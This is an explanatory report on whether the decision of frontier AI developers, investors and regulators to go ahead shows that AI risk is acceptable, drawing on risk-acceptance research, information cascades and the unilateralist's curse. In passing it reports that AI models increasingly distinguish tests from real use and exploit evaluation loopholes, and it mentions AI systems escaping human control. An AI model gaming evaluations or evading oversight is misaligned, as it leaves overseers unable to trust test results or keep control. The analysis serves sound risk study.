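# Inferring that a risk is acceptable because capable institutions went ahead

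## What does the inference claim, and what would make it sound?

People often decide whether a risk is acceptable by looking at who has already taken it. When a large company has built something, a government has permitted it and an insurer covers it, onlookers conclude that the danger cannot be serious, because organisations with that much money and expertise must have looked into it. Everyday versions of this reasoning include "They would not build it if it were dangerous" and "someone must have checked". A more personal version is that the founders have children and would not put their own families at risk.

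In this report, *the inference* is the step from "capable organisations went ahead" to "the risk is acceptable". An organisation goes ahead when it makes a decision, visible to outsiders, to build, release, buy, fund, insure or permit something. A risk is acceptable if somebody judges it worth taking for the benefits, by some standard. Calling a risk acceptable is a weaker claim than calling it small, and much weaker than saying there is no risk.

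Most reasoning of this kind does no harm. Hardly anyone inspects a lift's cables before stepping in, and it would be impractical to check every such risk personally. The question of when this reasoning is sound has become pressing for artificial intelligence because the possible harms are so large and outsiders can check so little. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. Some of these risks are catastrophic, meaning that they could kill very many people or do irreversible damage. For example, a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or AI systems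 might escape human control. Few members of the public can test a model for either danger, but they can see that developers keep releasing models and that investors keep funding them.

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed the idea of an AI takeover and said, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). He had other reasons for doubting the danger, including that a machine in a data centre has an off switch. But the remark also works as a rule about how developers behave, and anyone who accepts the rule can infer that a system is safe just from the fact that a developer is building it.

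### From conduct to judgment, and from judgment to fact

People who make this inference usually don't notice that it has two steps. They first conclude that the institutions must have judged the risk acceptable, since they went ahead. They then conclude from that judgment that the risk is acceptable.

We can't infer that someone judged a risk acceptable from the fact that they went ahead if their reasons had little to do with the size of the risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, but also that one person's choice of employer hardly changes the odds, since a rival would carry on if this company stopped. The job also pays very well. Such an engineer keeps working without ever having judged the technology's risk acceptable. An organisation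 may also go ahead without making any judgment about the risk because nobody there considered it.

The step from judgment to fact can fail even when the judgment is sincere, because the people who made it may have been mistaken or used a standard that others would reject. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of public statements compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting a 25% chance in September 2025 on things going "really, really badly". Anthropic has continued to build and release models since. The company may be right to do so, but an onlooker who took its releases as a sign that its leadership saw little danger would have been mistaken.

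The inference runs as follows. If the risk were unacceptable, capable institutions would have stopped; they did not stop; therefore the risk is acceptable. The argument is valid, so whether it is sound depends on the first premise. That premise is about what these institutions would have done if the risk had been unacceptable, which nobody has observed.

### Five conditions

That premise holds to the extent that five conditions hold.

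*Coverage* means that someone examined this risk rather than a related one. A bank that lends money for a data centre will look hard at whether the borrower can repay. Its approval is therefore evidence about repayment, but almost no evidence about whether the models trained there could help someone make a weapon.

*Detection* means that the examination would have found a problem if there were one. This depends less on the number of tests than on how they perform on a project that is in fact bad, so a developer can spend a great deal on testing and still do poorly on this condition. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

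*Stopping* means that a bad finding would have halted the project. Whether it would have depends on who hears of the finding, what authority they have and how much they stand to lose by acting on it. It also depends on what counts as a bad finding, since real results are often unclear. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards may well have been sensible, but from the outside, a release that follows an unresolved worry looks the same as one that follows a clean result.

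*Independence* means that the checks do not all rest on one source. If an investor relies on the developer's test report, and a customer relies on the investor, three organisations have gone ahead based on one check. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, each newcomer copies the earlier decisions regardless of its own evidence.

*Shared standard* means that the people exposed to the risk would accept what the decider accepts. A company may examine a risk thoroughly, measure it correctly, and go ahead because the trade-off is good for the company.

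LeCun's favourite comparison, between AI and aviation, depends on two of these conditions, coverage and detection, without stating them. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview, he likened fears of a sudden AI takeover to imagining that the builders of the first transatlantic jet would put a thousand people aboard without any testing and hope for the best. Nobody would be so stupid, and aviation did take decades to mature. But the comparison holds only if developers test for the relevant danger, as aircraft makers do, and the danger shows up in tests, as a weak wing does.

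Most of these conditions have a counterpart in ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a five-stage process for bringing risk down to an acceptable level: an organisation plans, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates whether they are acceptable and mitigates those that are not. Coverage corresponds roughly to identification, detection to analysis, and stopping to evaluation and mitigation. During planning, the organisation sets its criteria for how much risk to accept. Independence has no matching stage, since the process describes the work of one organisation and independence is a relation between several. The paper adds that existing AI-specific standards mostly address narrow AI systems and were largely written before frontier AI arrived. So a developer that follows a recognised standard may still be working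 from a list of risks that leaves out the ones in question.

### How much should going ahead reassure anyone?

The inference is sound only if coverage, detection and stopping all work, and a little arithmetic shows how reliable they must be together. Suppose a project's risk is either acceptable or unacceptable. The news that the project went ahead is evidence only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the other is true.

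Let *c* be the chance that someone examines an unacceptable risk, *d* the chance that an examination, once made, finds it out, and *s* the chance that the finding, once made, stops the project. Then:

P(stopped, if unacceptable) = *c* × *d* × *s*

P(goes ahead, if unacceptable) = 1 − (*c* × *d* × *s*)

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so multiplying them is valid even if organisations that are good at one of the three tend to be good at the others.

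Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability that a project's risk is unacceptable, and that acceptable projects go ahead 95% of the time, with false alarms stopping the rest. Suppose also that the checks are middling, so that institutions examine 80% of unacceptable risks, recognize half of those they examine, and act on half of those they recognize. The checks then stop 20% of unacceptable projects, and the other 80% go ahead. Out of 1,000 projects, 160 of the 200 unacceptable ones and 760 of the 800 acceptable ones go ahead. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 to 0.95, or about 0.84. Seeing a project go ahead therefore lowers the observer's probability that its risk is unacceptable from 20% to 160 in 920, or about 17%.

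If the checks are excellent, the fact that a project went ahead is strong evidence that its risk is acceptable. If the three chances are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99, their product is 0.93, and only about 14 of the 200 unacceptable projects get through. Those 14 are a little under 2% of the 774 projects that go ahead.

| Examined | Found out | Stopped | Chance that a bad project is stopped | Probability that a project is bad, given that it went ahead |
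|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 2% |

The middle rows show that an organisation with superb testing and a weak will to stop does about as well as one with a strong will and weak testing, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Even 0.9 on all three factors, which sounds like a well-run organisation, leaves about a third of the original worry.

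These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured *c*, *d* and *s* for frontier AI. The rates also have to be for the kind of danger at issue, because an organisation that catches 95% of ordinary defects may catch far fewer of a kind it has never seen. The 20% is the probability that the project's risk is above the acceptable level, not the probability of a catastrophe.

A gap between the company's standards and the public's weakens the inference as much as a weak link in the chain does. Suppose that half of the projects the public would find unacceptable are acceptable to the company running them. However well the company tests, it has no reason to stop those projects, so they go ahead at the usual rate of 95%. Even with the excellent checks in the last row, an observer who sees a project proceed should then put the chance that it is unacceptable to the public at about 12%, compared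 with 2% if the company and the public shared a standard.

### Acceptable to whom?

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in *Science* that the acceptable level of risk could be inferred from what society already tolerates. He assumed that a society arrives by long trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the dangers of its technologies and their benefits, so statistics on deaths and economic benefits should reveal that balance. He concluded that people accept risks they choose, such as skiing, at about a thousand times the level they accept for risks imposed on them, and that the tolerated risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

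This method of *revealed preferences* applies the inference to a whole society. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues criticised it in 1978, objecting that it relies on past behaviour as a guide to present values, depends on people having known the risks and had real alternatives, and leaves out who bears the danger and who gets the benefits. It also gives too little weight to harms that take a long time to appear, such as cancers that develop decades after exposure to a substance. A society that tolerates a risk may simply not have noticed it, rather than having weighed it and accepted it.

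Fischhoff and colleagues then surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, asking them to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. Participants generally thought current risks were unacceptably high, and the risks they perceived bore little systematic relation to the benefits. The levels of risk they called acceptable did rise with the benefits, so Starr was right that people will accept more danger for more gain. Seventy-six members of one civic organisation don't represent a whole country, and what people say about risk may differ from what they would pay to avoid it. The result still shows that people can tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable.

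The participants also rated each risk on nine attributes, such as whether people take it on voluntarily, how new it is and how much dread it arouses. The nine attributes reduced to two underlying dimensions, which predicted how much risk a participant would accept for a given benefit. Psychologists still use this framework; Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) returned to it nearly four decades later in *What makes risk acceptable?*

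For frontier AI, the distinction between chosen and imposed risks matters most. Developers and their investors choose their exposure and expect to profit from it, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm have not chosen theirs. By Starr's figures, developers and investors might accept a risk a thousand times greater than these bystanders would, so a developer's willingness to run a risk is a poor guide to a bystander's.

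The same ambiguity appears in risk standards. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could follow ISO 31000 faithfully and truthfully report that its risks are acceptable after considering mainly the risks to itself.

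### What people assume about official vetting

Surveys suggest that many people assume that the coverage condition holds. For a study of drug advertising published in 1999, researchers telephoned 329 adults in Sacramento County, California, and found that 43% wrongly thought manufacturers could advertise only "completely safe" drugs. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, cites the same figure and also reports that 50% wrongly believed the government had to approve the advertisements in advance.

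A similar pattern appears with dietary supplements, which US authorities do not approve for safety before sale. In *Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements*, a survey of active-duty US soldiers, 30.3% believed that the government requires all marketed supplements to be safe, but only 3.8% believed that it requires them to work. People apparently find it much easier to imagine officials removing dangerous products than useless ones. The belief also affects confidence in supplements, and perhaps behaviour. *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use*, a review of research on military personnel, mentions focus-group participants who trusted supplements because they thought the US Food and Drug Administration approves every label.

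People who know little about a type of product seem more likely to assume that it has been proved to work. *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements* found that 45.7% of respondents took at least one of three advertisements to mean that clinical trials had proved the product's efficacy. The share was 53.9% among people with little or no knowledge of supplements and 28.2% among the well informed.

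Evidence about AI is thinner and concerns everyday uses. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation from official schemes if the advice went badly. An earlier study suggests how such beliefs arise. For the DRCF's *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024), which two UK regulators commissioned, researchers talked at length with 45 people, most of whom had never considered whether anyone regulates these tools. Participants "fill in the gaps", the researchers wrote, by assuming that the rules they know from banking apply. A well-known brand made them trust the tools more. The sample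 is too small to show how common this is, but these participants made a simple version of the inference when they treated a familiar name as a substitute for a check.

Americans sound warier when pollsters ask about the technology as a whole. A CBS News poll found that most doubt government policy will ensure that people use AI appropriately. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% favoured requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and only 9% thought the industry's own regulatory proposals were mainly meant to protect the public. But support for a review doesn't show whether people think one already takes place. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model is safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation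 to have an opinion.

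## Are several organisations going ahead more reassuring than one?

People who can't assess a technology themselves can still count the organisations that have taken it up. For frontier models, these include the companies that build them, the investors that fund them and the large firms that buy access. A higher count is stronger evidence that the risk is acceptable if each organisation judged the matter for itself, because a dozen are unlikely to all overlook the same danger. But if they were influenced by what the others did, the inference can be badly wrong, even when all of them are honest and reason perfectly.

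### How a run of decisions stops carrying information

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's (1992) model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* covers the adoption of any behaviour, including risky projects. Suppose organisations decide one after another whether to go ahead with the same kind of project, and its risk is equally likely at the outset to be acceptable or unacceptable. Each organisation has a private signal, meaning evidence the others can't see, such as the result of an internal test, and the signal is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees what earlier organisations did, but not why. Each goes ahead if it thinks the risk is more likely acceptable than not, and tosses a coin if the chances look equal.

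The first organisation has only its own signal, so it goes ahead if the signal is good and holds back if it is bad. Anyone watching can work out its signal from its decision.

Suppose the first organisation goes ahead. If the second organisation's signal is also good, it goes ahead too. If its signal is bad, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Suppose the second organisation also goes ahead, because of either its signal or the coin. The third knows that the first had a good signal and that the second probably did. The two decisions put the chance that the risk is acceptable at about 75%. If the third organisation's own signal is bad, the chance falls to 57%, which is still more than half. The third organisation therefore goes ahead whichever signal it gets, and it is rational to do so.

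An information cascade begins at this point. The fourth organisation learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have gone ahead whatever its own signal was. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and makes the same choice, as does every organisation after it. If the first two organisations hold back, a cascade starts in the other direction. If one goes ahead and the other holds back, their signals must have been opposite, and the third is in the same position as the first was.

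Cascades start quickly. If each organisation's test is 70% accurate, a cascade has begun after two decisions in 79% of runs and after four decisions in about 96%. The tenth organisation acts on its own evidence in only about one run in 500. In the other runs, its decision adds no information, however good its test was.

The chance that the cascade settles on the right answer, where *p* is the accuracy of a signal, is:

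P(correct cascade) = *p*(*p* + 1) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

For *p* = 0.7 this comes to about 75%, so about 25% of runs end with everyone wrong. One organisation deciding alone would err 30% of the time, so watching the others helps very little. If 11 organisations instead revealed their signals and went with the majority, they would err only about 8% of the time.

An onlooker who ignores the difference can badly misjudge the risk. The table shows the probability that a risk is unacceptable after every organisation so far has gone ahead, assuming even odds at the start.

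| Organisations that went ahead | If each decided alone | If each saw the earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 7% | 25% |
| 11 | 0.01% | 25% |

The 25% figure depends on details of the set-up. In a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues assume that an organisation facing a tie follows its own signal. Two decisions to go ahead then reveal two good signals, and the share of runs that end in the wrong choice falls to about 16%. It rises to almost 30% if everyone knows that the first organisation has slightly better evidence than the rest. The second organisation then copies the first whatever its own signal, so the whole industry acts on a single signal. A pioneer with a reputation for care can therefore make its followers' decisions less informative.

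Initial optimism has a similar effect. Suppose the organisations start with the 20% probability of an unacceptable risk used earlier, instead of even odds. An organisation with a bad signal would then still think the risk 63% likely to be acceptable. Even the first organisation would therefore go ahead whatever its tests showed, and the whole industry could proceed without test results affecting any decision. The model does assume that organisations proceed whenever the risk is more likely to be acceptable than not. Anyone weighing a possible catastrophe should demand much better odds, and under a stricter rule it would take more to persuade organisations to go ahead.

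### Why new evidence can break a cascade

A cascade rests on very little evidence, however many organisations have joined it, so a small amount of public information can break it. Suppose an outside laboratory publishes a bad result that is only as reliable as one private signal. The chance that the risk is acceptable drops from 75% to 57%. If the next organisation's own signal is also bad, the chance falls to 36% and it holds back. Its decision now depends on its own signal, so later organisations can learn from what it does.

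Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such disclosures help when signals are 75% accurate. Without disclosures, the thousandth actor is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand decisions raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. They cite a New Mexico village as a possible real case of a reversal. The share of growers there planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse.

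So an onlooker should usually prefer one more piece of published evidence to one more organisation going ahead. If everyone can see the evidence each organisation has, beliefs converge on the truth as that evidence accumulates. Decisions also reveal more when there are more options than yes and no, because a company that can choose any level of caution shows how worried it is by the level it picks. But more options don't always help. In a similar model that the economist Abhijit Banerjee published in 1992, people could choose any point on a line but were rewarded only for choosing exactly the correct one. They could still all settle on the same wrong point, since moving even slightly away from a predecessor's choice meant giving up the chance that the predecessor was exactly right.

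AI developers publish some of their test results and choose among safeguards as well as deciding whether to release, so the bare model is too pessimistic about them. It better fits a customer or small investor who sees only that other firms have signed up.

### What happened in the laboratory

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with groups of six people, who took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using and earned money for correct guesses. Each participant knew the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball, which pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses were lopsided enough to start one, but participants broke away from them more often than the theory predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that participants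 broke away more than 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted the cascade, and nearly 5% of the time when it agreed.

Goeree and colleagues then ran much longer sequences, of 20 or 40 people. Cascades formed in all 322 sequences but lasted to the end in only 25. Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had a private signal against it, so people later in the sequence could learn from a break. Cascades that gave way to their opposite went from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

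*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type and found that people follow others too little. Participants should have dropped their own signal as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against it exceeded two to one. When they should have followed others, participants did so only 44% of the time. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found the same bias, but weaker. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had fixed it in advance. Using the true values and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues put the figure at 60%.

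This stubbornness helps the inference, because if organisations trust their own evidence more than the theory says they should, even a late decision to go ahead carries some information. To estimate how much, suppose that organisations in a cascade break away at the rates from Anderson and Holt's experiment, 25% of the time when their signal is bad and 5% when it is good, and that signals are right two-thirds of the time. Each further organisation that goes ahead then lowers the odds that the risk is unacceptable by about 8%. An independent decision to go ahead would halve those odds, so it takes about nine late joiners to equal one independent judgment. On the same assumptions, an organisation that holds back raises the odds by more than half, so a single refusal deserves much more attention than another organisation joining in.

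Organisations may rely less on their own evidence than these participants did. The experimenters gave everyone a signal for free, whereas a company must pay for its tests, and an investor must pay for an expert to read them. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that being able to watch others weakens the incentive to gather evidence at all, and an organisation that gathers none has no signal of its own to overweight. People who do have a signal don't always overweight it. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018), participants with high-quality signals followed the crowd more than they should have after seeing a handful of identical choices that contradicted those signals. They would have done better had they never seen the others' choices.

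Onlookers face the different problem of counting opinions that already include other opinions. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) gave each participant a private number and asked for the sum of that number and all the numbers given to people who had moved earlier. When participants moved one at a time, they only had to add their number to the previous entry, and 75% did. In a second version, they moved in groups of four. The third group saw the second group's four entries, each of which already included all of the first group's numbers. To avoid counting those numbers four times, participants had to add up the second group's entries and subtract three times the first group's total. Only about 35% subtracted anything. The late entries were far too extreme, and on average participants would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone else.

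Few real situations require such explicit arithmetic, so the experiment can't show how large the error is elsewhere. But it is the same mistake to count an investor as a second opinion when the investor relied on the developer's tests.

### Being wrong in company

In a cascade, organisations copy others because they think the others may know something. They may also copy to protect their reputations. The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this in 1990 for managers making investment decisions. In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers tend to receive similar signals because their signals reflect the same truth, while the other managers' signals are noise. An employer therefore judges a manager partly by results and partly by whether the decision matched what other managers did.

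Suppose the first manager invests and the second has evidence that the project is bad. If the second invests too and the project fails, the employer may conclude that both were able and were misled by the same bad luck. A manager who fails alone has no such excuse. It can therefore be in the second manager's interest to invest even when the project looks poor on the evidence as a whole. This differs from a cascade, where each follower makes the best bet it can with what it knows, because the second manager may know that the bet is bad.

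In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott tested a related incentive in the laboratory. They rewarded people for conforming in one version of the urn game and observed substantial cascades.

The same incentive could work on an AI company. An executive who holds a model back looks timid if rivals release similar ones without incident, while one who releases alongside them and runs into trouble can say the whole industry judged the risk the same way. It is hard to tell how much this sways real release decisions, because a company that fears for its reputation behaves much like one that fears losing customers. In either case, an onlooker should give the later decisions less weight. New evidence may also do less to break up this kind of herd, because the penalty for standing alone remains after the evidence changes and may grow as more companies join.

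### How independent are AI developers' safety frameworks?

In AI, outsiders can partly trace which companies copied others. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy on which catastrophic risks it would test for and what safeguards it would apply. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

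Twelve frameworks may reflect fewer than twelve separate conclusions about which dangers matter and how to catch them. Many companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish a framework, and California now requires large developers to do so. A company that adopts a framework because of a promise or a law reveals little about its own view of the risk. The laws don't provide an independent opinion either, since Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

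A company that copies another's policy can still test its own models, and the results may well be informative, so this isn't strictly an information cascade. Copying undermines the coverage condition most, because a danger missing from the original list will be missing from the copies.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose all twelve companies' models share the same danger. Each company's list has an 80% chance of including it, and a company that tests for it has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that all twelve miss the danger is about 0.2% if they drew up their lists independently, but about 20% if they all use one list, almost entirely because that list might omit the danger. The real frameworks fall somewhere between these extremes.

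In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, the median was 18% and the lowest score was 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. Since that is 20 points above Anthropic's score, other companies must have done more than copy Anthropic's framework, making some commitments that are missing or weaker in it.

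However, the gaps are in much the same places. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and tended to keep to set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their plans for preventing a loss of control over AI systems were mostly descriptions of research still to do. Shared gaps don't prove copying, because the companies may all be stuck on the same unsolved problems. Whatever the cause, if every company's tests would miss the same danger, twelve clean results are little better evidence that it is absent than one. The scores cover what companies wrote down, and some may do more or less in practice.

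The thresholds are also not fully independent. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could let standards weaken collectively. If a company considers only the risk its model adds to existing dangers, each release by a rival makes the company's next release easier to justify. Testing methods can overlap too, and three developers have used the same outside testing vendor.

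Much of this similarity has an innocent explanation, because good practice also spreads by copying. When one company works out a useful safeguard, the others can see that it is feasible, and they have no good reason to invent a worse one just to be independent. By Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the typical company could triple its score just by adopting what its peers already do. Anthropic's current policy commits it to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable, which Williams and Freund welcome. Such copying can make every company's models safer while making the companies' agreement less informative, so an onlooker can welcome it and still have reason not to count twelve frameworks as twelve independent opinions. Copying can also spread weaker standards. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now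 follow it in loosening their commitments, without adding the public reporting that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

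## Are those who go ahead the ones most likely to have underestimated the risk?

Even if organisations judge the harm honestly and independently, the one most likely to start a harmful project is the one that most underestimates the harm. Onlookers also see its decision more easily than the refusals of others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse, which is the tendency for a harmful project to go ahead more often as more actors are each able to start it alone.

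One of their examples is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but there were virtually none until 1859, when Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they soon became the country's most reviled pest.

### Why auction winners overpay

The idea comes from auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Their geologists' estimates may be right on average, but the highest bid usually comes from a company whose geologists overestimated the tract's value. Engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described this winner's curse in 1971. Thaler and Imas (2025) recount in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that the engineers had noticed that the auctions the company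 won were not a random sample of those it entered.

The effect can appear even when most bidders are too cautious. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes 48 classroom auctions of jars each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

Large firms with expert staff have also suffered the winner's curse. Of 1,223 drilling leases issued in the Gulf of Mexico between 1954 and 1969, 62% were dry and only 22% made a profit. A later analysis with different financial assumptions found that the leases were profitable overall, but that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. In a laboratory auction, construction managers whose firms regularly bid for contracts did no better than students. The experimenters concluded that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that didn't work in an unfamiliar setting.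 If that is right, a company's success in established markets is weak evidence that it will avoid the curse with a new technology.

### Five careful actors and one bad project

In an auction each bidder wants to profit. Bostrom and colleagues assume instead that every actor cares only about the common good, and starts a project only if its benefits to everyone seem to exceed its harms. Let *V* be the project's true value, which is negative if the risk is not worth taking. Nobody knows *V*, so each actor relies on an estimate, equal to *V* plus an independent random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, then:

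P(a given actor goes ahead) = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

P(at least one of *N* actors goes ahead) = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the actors' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the project goes ahead 58% of the time. That rises to 82% with ten actors and 87% with twelve, the number of AI companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored.

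In this model, the actors who go ahead with the project value it at about +0.5 on average, although its true value is −1. This happens even though nobody is reckless and the estimates are right on average.

Actors who know about the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if projects worth +1 and −1 are equally common, each of four actors should proceed only if its estimate exceeds 1. That rule cuts the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. Agreeing to follow a majority vote also works well, cutting the chance that five actors go ahead with the bad project from 58% to 3%. Real groups have sometimes shown this kind of restraint, as when American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines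 genetic material from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together.

### What should an onlooker count?

An onlooker who hears that a project has gone ahead should ask how many actors could have started it and how many declined. These numbers can matter more than anything known about the actor that went ahead. Suppose a project is worth either −1 or +1, and the onlooker starts with the 20% probability of a bad project used earlier. The table shows how that probability should change if the actors judge independently and don't correct for the curse.

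| What the onlooker learns | Probability that the project is bad |
|---|---|
| Only one actor could start it, and did | 5% |
| At least one of five started it | 13% |
| At least one of ten started it | 17% |
| All five went ahead | less than 0.01% |
| Three of five went ahead and two declined | 5% |
| Two of five went ahead and three declined | 57% |
| One of five went ahead and four declined | 97% |

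If at least one of ten actors goes ahead, that is almost no evidence that the project is good, because someone probably would have done so either way. All five actors in a group going ahead is very strong evidence that it is good, so the curse is no reason to distrust a real consensus. In this example, each refusal cancels one decision to proceed, so three decisions to proceed and two refusals are no stronger evidence than a single actor's decision to proceed.

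The figure for all five depends heavily on independence. If there is a 1% chance that the actors share a blind spot leading them all to approve a bad project, the probability rises about a hundredfold, to 0.6%. Copying, discussed above, would raise it further.

A case from the 1970s resembles the last row. Probably only four governments then knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, a US magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public from scrutinizing nuclear policy. A reader who saw only the article would not have seen the four governments' decisions against publishing. Those decisions deserve less weight than the refusals in the table, since governments have selfish reasons to guard such a secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was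 a mistake.

### Has acting alone usually turned out well?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the curse. They concede that history does not clearly support the principle, because people whom most of their contemporaries opposed have often brought about progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

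"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several explanations for why independent action seems to have worked out well in the past. People may remember the successes better than the failures. Past societies may also have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 draft adds that the good results may have been luck, since all those separate ventures may amount to one large bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well.

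*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that the pressures against acting alone are as strong as ever, since dissenters still risk punishment or lost funding. It argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further, and recommends arguing from specific harms instead. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform enough by instinct to offset the curse. One reader of the essay replied that acting alone may be good but could suddenly stop being so, because some new technologies could do irreversible damage.

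These objections are mostly about how actors should behave. An onlooker can agree that the world needs more mavericks and still conclude that a project that four out of five capable judges declined is probably worse than one that all five joined. If most past ventures turned out well, the onlooker should start with a probability below 20% but still take refusals into account.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often limit the curse. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of development exist partly to catch dangers. Armstrong thinks such protection is weakest for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI would combine all three, though the AI of 2016 did not. Governments have since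 begun to regulate frontier AI, but a developer still doesn't need its rivals' agreement to release a model.

### Who is missing from view in AI?

Refusals to build frontier AI are hard to count. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors lack the means to start a project only because they decided early on that it was a bad idea. A firm that considered training a frontier model and decided against it has little reason to announce the decision. Many other firms must have stayed out because of the cost, so their absence is not evidence about the risk. Researchers who never applied for a job at a developer are even harder to count.

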